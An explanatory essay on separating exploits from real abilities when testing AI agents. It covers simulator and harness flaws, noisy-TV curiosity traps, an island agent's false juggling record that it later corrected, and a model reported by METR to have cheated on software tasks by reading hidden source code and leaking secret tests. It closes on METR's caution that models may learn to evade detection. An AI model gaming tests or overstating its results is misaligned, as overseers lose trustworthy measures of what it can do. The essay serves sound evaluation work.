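The same behaviour can then be an exploit for one claim but not for another. Box surfing is an exploit if the claim is that seekers can get into a shelter after the hiders have locked the ramps away, because the seekers would lose this ability if agents could only push themselves along while standing on the ground. It doesn't affect the claim that seekers can climb over a wall with a ramp, since they did that long before they surfed. To test a third claim, that seekers find new uses for objects when an old method stops working, the researchers would have to correct the movement rule,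 continue training, and see whether the seekers found another way in.

The tester still has to decide what counts as a flaw. This is easy when a simulator departs from its specification or from the real physics it is supposed to imitate. It is harder in an invented world, where low gravity or rocks that produce cubes may be part of the design.

An exploit also differs from goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal. It didn't depend on any flaw in the game's software, so repairing the simulator wouldn't have corrected the goal.

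### Where the flaw can be

| Location of the flaw | Example | Ability that the agent may not have |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Seekers ride on boxes | Getting past a wall under ordinary physics |
| Harness | A model finds the expected answer in hidden source code | Solving the task |
| The agent's own success check | A program counts a catch although the block never flew | Juggling |
| Diversity metric or judge | Two nearly identical behaviours get very different profiles | Inventing a wide range of activities |
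| Intrinsic reward | An agent stays in front of a screen showing random images | Exploring the world |

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the harness example while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In another task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. The early island agents that read their world's source code had a similar opportunity. A harness flaw can also hide a success. During one of the island skill tests, an agent placed a block but read a message saying the spot was occupied. It later worked out that the message was a delayed result.

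An agent that never sees a diversity metric can't aim for a high score on it, although it may get one by accident. In Habitats, however, the model that plans new rewards receives the diversity score. If the score counted different reward programs, the planner could raise it by having the same game written in different code. Bolouri and colleagues prevent this by comparing what the trained policies do. The rescaling can still exaggerate tiny differences, and a planner that tries whatever raises the score could exploit this without anyone intending it, though there is no evidence that this planner did.

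A judge that reads the agent's commentary can likewise overrate an agent that calls every throw a new sport.

### The noisy screen

A flaw in an intrinsic reward can defeat its purpose. In the simplest form of artificial curiosity, the agent gets more reward the worse it predicts the next observation. This encourages exploration as long as experience improves the predictions. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict their exact movement, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching them, even though they don't matter to it.

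Researchers usually illustrate this problem with a television that shows one of 16 images at random each time the agent presses a button. Even an agent with a perfect model of the television can't predict the next image, so its average surprise stays at log₂ 16 = 4 bits per press. A wall that never changes gives 0 bits once the agent has learned what it looks like. An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore get more reward from the television than from the wall, however long it trains.

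*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding such a television to a maze. The television slowed learning drastically, but in some long runs the agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

The 2017 paper's solution was to have the agent predict only things that it can control or that can affect it, which excludes the leaves. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) states that this fails when the agent has a remote control for a TV, because its actions then change the picture. An older solution, from 1991, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions.

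*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the original reward for prediction error with the 1991 reward for improvement. The agents moved around a grid of 900 cells, half of which showed 200 new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for error still had an average prediction error of 7.11 on the predictable half. This was close to the unavoidable error of 7.07 on the random half, so the agent had apparently learned almost nothing useful. The agent rewarded for improvement had an error of 2.94 on the predictable half, which was much lower but still short of fully learning it.

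An agent stuck at the screen could pass several tests of enjoyment, because it would choose the screen over other activities, return to it after an interruption, and give up commands to keep watching. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this behaviour as reward hacking. That is right if the claim being tested is that curiosity makes the agent explore, but it would still be true that the agent prefers the screen. The tester could learn more by checking whether the agent tires of the screen, since an agent rewarded for raw prediction error would have no reason to.

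### Fifty juggling cycles in 2.4 seconds

Agent 10 on the island gave a clear example of a faulty success check. It could already throw a block straight up and catch it with the pickup command. In its 22nd hour, it wrote a program to juggle two blocks. The program threw them about a tenth of a second apart, waited 2.5 seconds for them to come down, then caught and immediately rethrew each one.

The program reported three successful cycles, then ten in a longer attempt. The agent called the technique "bulletproof" and recorded that both blocks had stayed in the air throughout. It built a Juggler's Monument from the rock, the ring and some blocks. It then tried to reach 50 cycles, and the program reported 50 out of 50 in 2.4 seconds.

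That was impossible. A block thrown at that speed takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come back. Since the two blocks fly at almost the same time, a cycle takes roughly as long as one throw:

50 cycles × 2.6 seconds = 130 seconds

The program had reported more than two minutes of juggling in less time than a single throw takes.

Cloos and colleagues worked out that, after the first cycle, the agent's program picked up each block before it had left pickup range. The agent can pick up anything within about 5.7 metres, and a thrown block stays within that range for roughly 80 milliseconds. The simulator carried out every throw and pickup correctly. The flaw was in the agent's program, which checked whether the pickup had succeeded but not whether the block had gone up and come down. Only the first of the 50 cycles was real, and probably only the first of the earlier ten.

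Agent 10 noticed the problem as soon as it saw the time, and called the false catches "feints". It added a wait of 1.4 seconds between cycles, completed one cycle, and then missed a block that was still too far away. With a wait of 2.4 seconds, it completed ten cycles in 30.7 seconds, or about 3.1 seconds per cycle, which is physically plausible. Under this stricter check, there is evidence that the agent can juggle two blocks for ten cycles, but not for 50. It didn't attempt 50 real cycles, which would have taken about two and a half minutes.

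This is good evidence that an agent can find and correct its own exploit. Nobody had offered a reward for the record or asked for an audit. The memory file included an instruction to rewrite disproven beliefs immediately, which may have encouraged the agent to withdraw its claim, but it contained nothing to indicate that 2.4 seconds was too short. Agent 1 was similarly careful when it measured the simulator's clock at 62 steps per second and corrected a note that listed it as 600.

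A tester still can't rely on agents to do this every time. Agent 10 had accepted the same mistake in its ten-cycle attempt and built a monument to it. Agent 12 never corrected its false note about jumping. Another agent attributed the ring's long flights to aerodynamics in its notes, although the simulator doesn't model air.

The false record is still in agent 10's event log because the instructions forbade deleting entries, so the agent added a correction below it. A program that searched the log for successes could find the record and miss the correction. The activity count would still be right, since agent 10 was trying to juggle even when the blocks barely left its reach.

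### The mid-jump throw

The mid-jump throw is harder to classify. On the island, a thrown block starts with this velocity:

v_block = s × d + 6 × up + 0.35 × v_body

Here s is the speed the agent specifies and d is the direction of the throw. Every throw gets an extra 6 metres per second upward. The last term adds 35% of the agent's velocity to the block's, so a block goes much higher if the agent releases it while rising.

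OpenAI's Codex added that last term when it wrote the code from a general description of the world that Cloos and colleagues gave it. They had not asked for the term and did not know that their simulator allowed the technique.

Agent 1 found the effect in its sixth hour. It jumped and threw a block straight up, expecting the block to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32.24. The agent then measured how high a jump carried a held block and got 12.56. Releasing the block from higher up didn't explain the difference, so the agent proposed that the block was also picking up some of the agent's speed.

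It then designed a good test. If only the height of the release mattered, a throw on the way down from a jump should still beat a throw from the ground. If the block also took on the agent's velocity, a falling agent should weaken the throw. The agent predicted a lower peak and tried it:

| Moment of release | Highest recorded position of the block |
|---|---|
| Standing on the ground | 19.55 |
| 0.20 seconds after the jump command, while rising | 32.24 |
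| 0.35 seconds after the jump command, while falling | 16.27 |

The falling throw peaked below the standing throw, as the agent had predicted. An hour later, the agent varied the timing and reached 43.95 with a delay of 0.10 seconds. It called this delay optimal, although it hadn't tried a shorter one. For a throw from a raised platform, it predicted about 54 but measured 62.03, so it understood the direction of the effect better than its size. Agent 9 made a different mistake about the size, concluding that a block takes on all of the thrower's velocity.

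Cloos and colleagues say that seven agents reported the technique and six discovered it. The seven had mid-jump throwing in their notes. To count as having discovered it, an agent also had to explain that velocity was transferred and run a test that separated this effect from the greater height of the release.

There is a strong case for calling this a discovery. The agents couldn't see the source code, so they had to learn the rule by experiment. The rule applies to every throw and doesn't depend on a rare error. It also holds for real objects, which keep the velocity of whoever throws them, so a world without it would be less realistic. The model's training data surely described the principle but couldn't have shown that it applied on this island.

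The case for calling the mid-jump throw an exploit rests on how the agents used it. One later skill test was to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground. The Spire's top is at a height of 20, just above the peak of agent 1's standing throw. The mid-jump throw can reach the top partly because of a number that no person chose. The agent can also jump about 6.5 metres, so throwing mid-jump adds far more height than it would for a person.

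The technique is better described as a discovery if the claim is that agents can find out how an unfamiliar world works. If someone removed the rule that jumping adds speed to a throw, an agent that tested its ideas as agent 1 did could still investigate, and should find that jumping no longer helps. If the claim is that agents can throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, the technique may well be an exploit. Erasing its notes on the technique made agent 1 much slower, but that experiment left the rule in place, and nobody has reported a run without it.

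### One model, three estimates

The way a tester counts exploits can matter more than anything else in the result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it calculated this in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
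| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 23 times the lowest, even though all three cover the same attempts by the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, but notes that prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

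Leaving out the attempts where a model cheated can distort its success rate. For example, a model might attempt 20 difficult tasks, solve 6 honestly, cheat on 8 and fail 6. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 6/20, or 30%, and counting it as success gives 14/20, or 70%. Leaving it out gives 6/12, or 50%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. But it may have cheated because those tasks were harder. In METR's data, leaving out the cheating also removed all results for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

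None of the three methods shows what the model would have done if cheating had been impossible. METR would have to fix the tasks and rerun them to find out.

### Checking a success

The tester can begin with the world logs, which require no new runs. For juggling, a program could count a catch only if the block had left the agent's reach since the last throw. Agent 10's 50 cycles should then count as one, and its later ten should still count as ten. The logs can't reveal a flaw in the physics, because they would record a seeker riding on a box like any other event. The tester's rule can also be wrong. This one would count a catch when a block rolled away along the ground and came back.

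If a success is in the logs but seems to depend on a flaw, the tester can repair the flaw and repeat the attempt. This only works for flaws that someone has noticed. For the mid-jump throw, the tester would change 0.35 to 0 and give the goal to two copies of agent 1, one with its full notes and one without those on throwing. The second copy is needed because the notes would now be false, and an agent that trusted them could waste the hour. A reinforcement learner needs further training after the repair, because it may never have had a reason to learn another method. The tester should also write a program that reaches the goal in the repaired world. If no such program can be written, the agent's failure is not evidence about its ability.

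Changing the physics and layout can reveal that an agent depends on details nobody suspected. The tester could raise gravity, move the Spire, or change the share of inherited velocity from 35% to 10%. An agent that understands the mid-jump throw should measure the effect again and adjust, while one that only remembers a delay of 0.10 seconds will keep missing. Some exploits would survive all these changes. Agent 10's program could still have recaptured blocks just after release, and an agent with access to the source code could read the new values.

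Before rerunning the judge without the agent's commentary, the tester should delete the agent's reasoning, chat messages, notes and program names. Program names can also be commentary, as when agent 1 called one of its programs "walk_with_hat". This check is too strict for make-believe, because a block on an agent's head looks the same whether the agent is pretending to wear a hat or has failed to notice the block. The tester should therefore report the judge's labels both with and without the commentary.

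An outside measure is one that the agent had no chance to optimise for. Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks, comparing them with untrained agents and with agents trained with an intrinsic reward for visiting unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. On a task that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the untrained agents, although they had built shelters for most of their training. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the original game to be easily reused. A good outside score is therefore evidence of a transferable skill, but a poor one doesn't prove that the original success was an exploit. The ten card objectives that Bolouri and colleagues fixed before their runs serve the same purpose, but they would lose their value if the planner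 received the scores.

Finally, the tester should publish three versions of the results, with exploits counted as successes, counted as failures and left out, and describe each exploit so that readers can disagree with its classification. As with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a single number means little without the conditions that produced it. The tester should also explain how thoroughly they searched for exploits, because finding few is reassuring only if the search would have found more had they existed. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

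The checks can lead to different conclusions about the same agent:

| Outcome | What the tester can still claim |
|---|---|
| The logs don't contain the success | The agent attempted the activity, but there is no evidence that it succeeded |
| The success survives the repair | The agent has the ability without the flaw |
| The success disappears after the repair, although another method would work | The agent can do this only in the original world, as far as anyone knows |
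| The success survives the repair but not a change of physics or layout | The agent has a method for one version of the world |
| The judge's label disappears without the narration | The activity depends on the agent's account of what it was doing |
| The agent does no better than newcomers on an outside measure | There is no evidence of a transferable skill, though the activity may still be the agent's own invention |

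Log checks are fast enough to run on every recorded success. Reruns take an hour or more each, so the tester should save them for successes that an important claim depends on. If the claim is about invention, the rerun should check whether the agent chose and pursued the activity. To support a claim about skill, the tester should repeat the best results first, because a hidden flaw is most likely in a record that far exceeds every other agent's.
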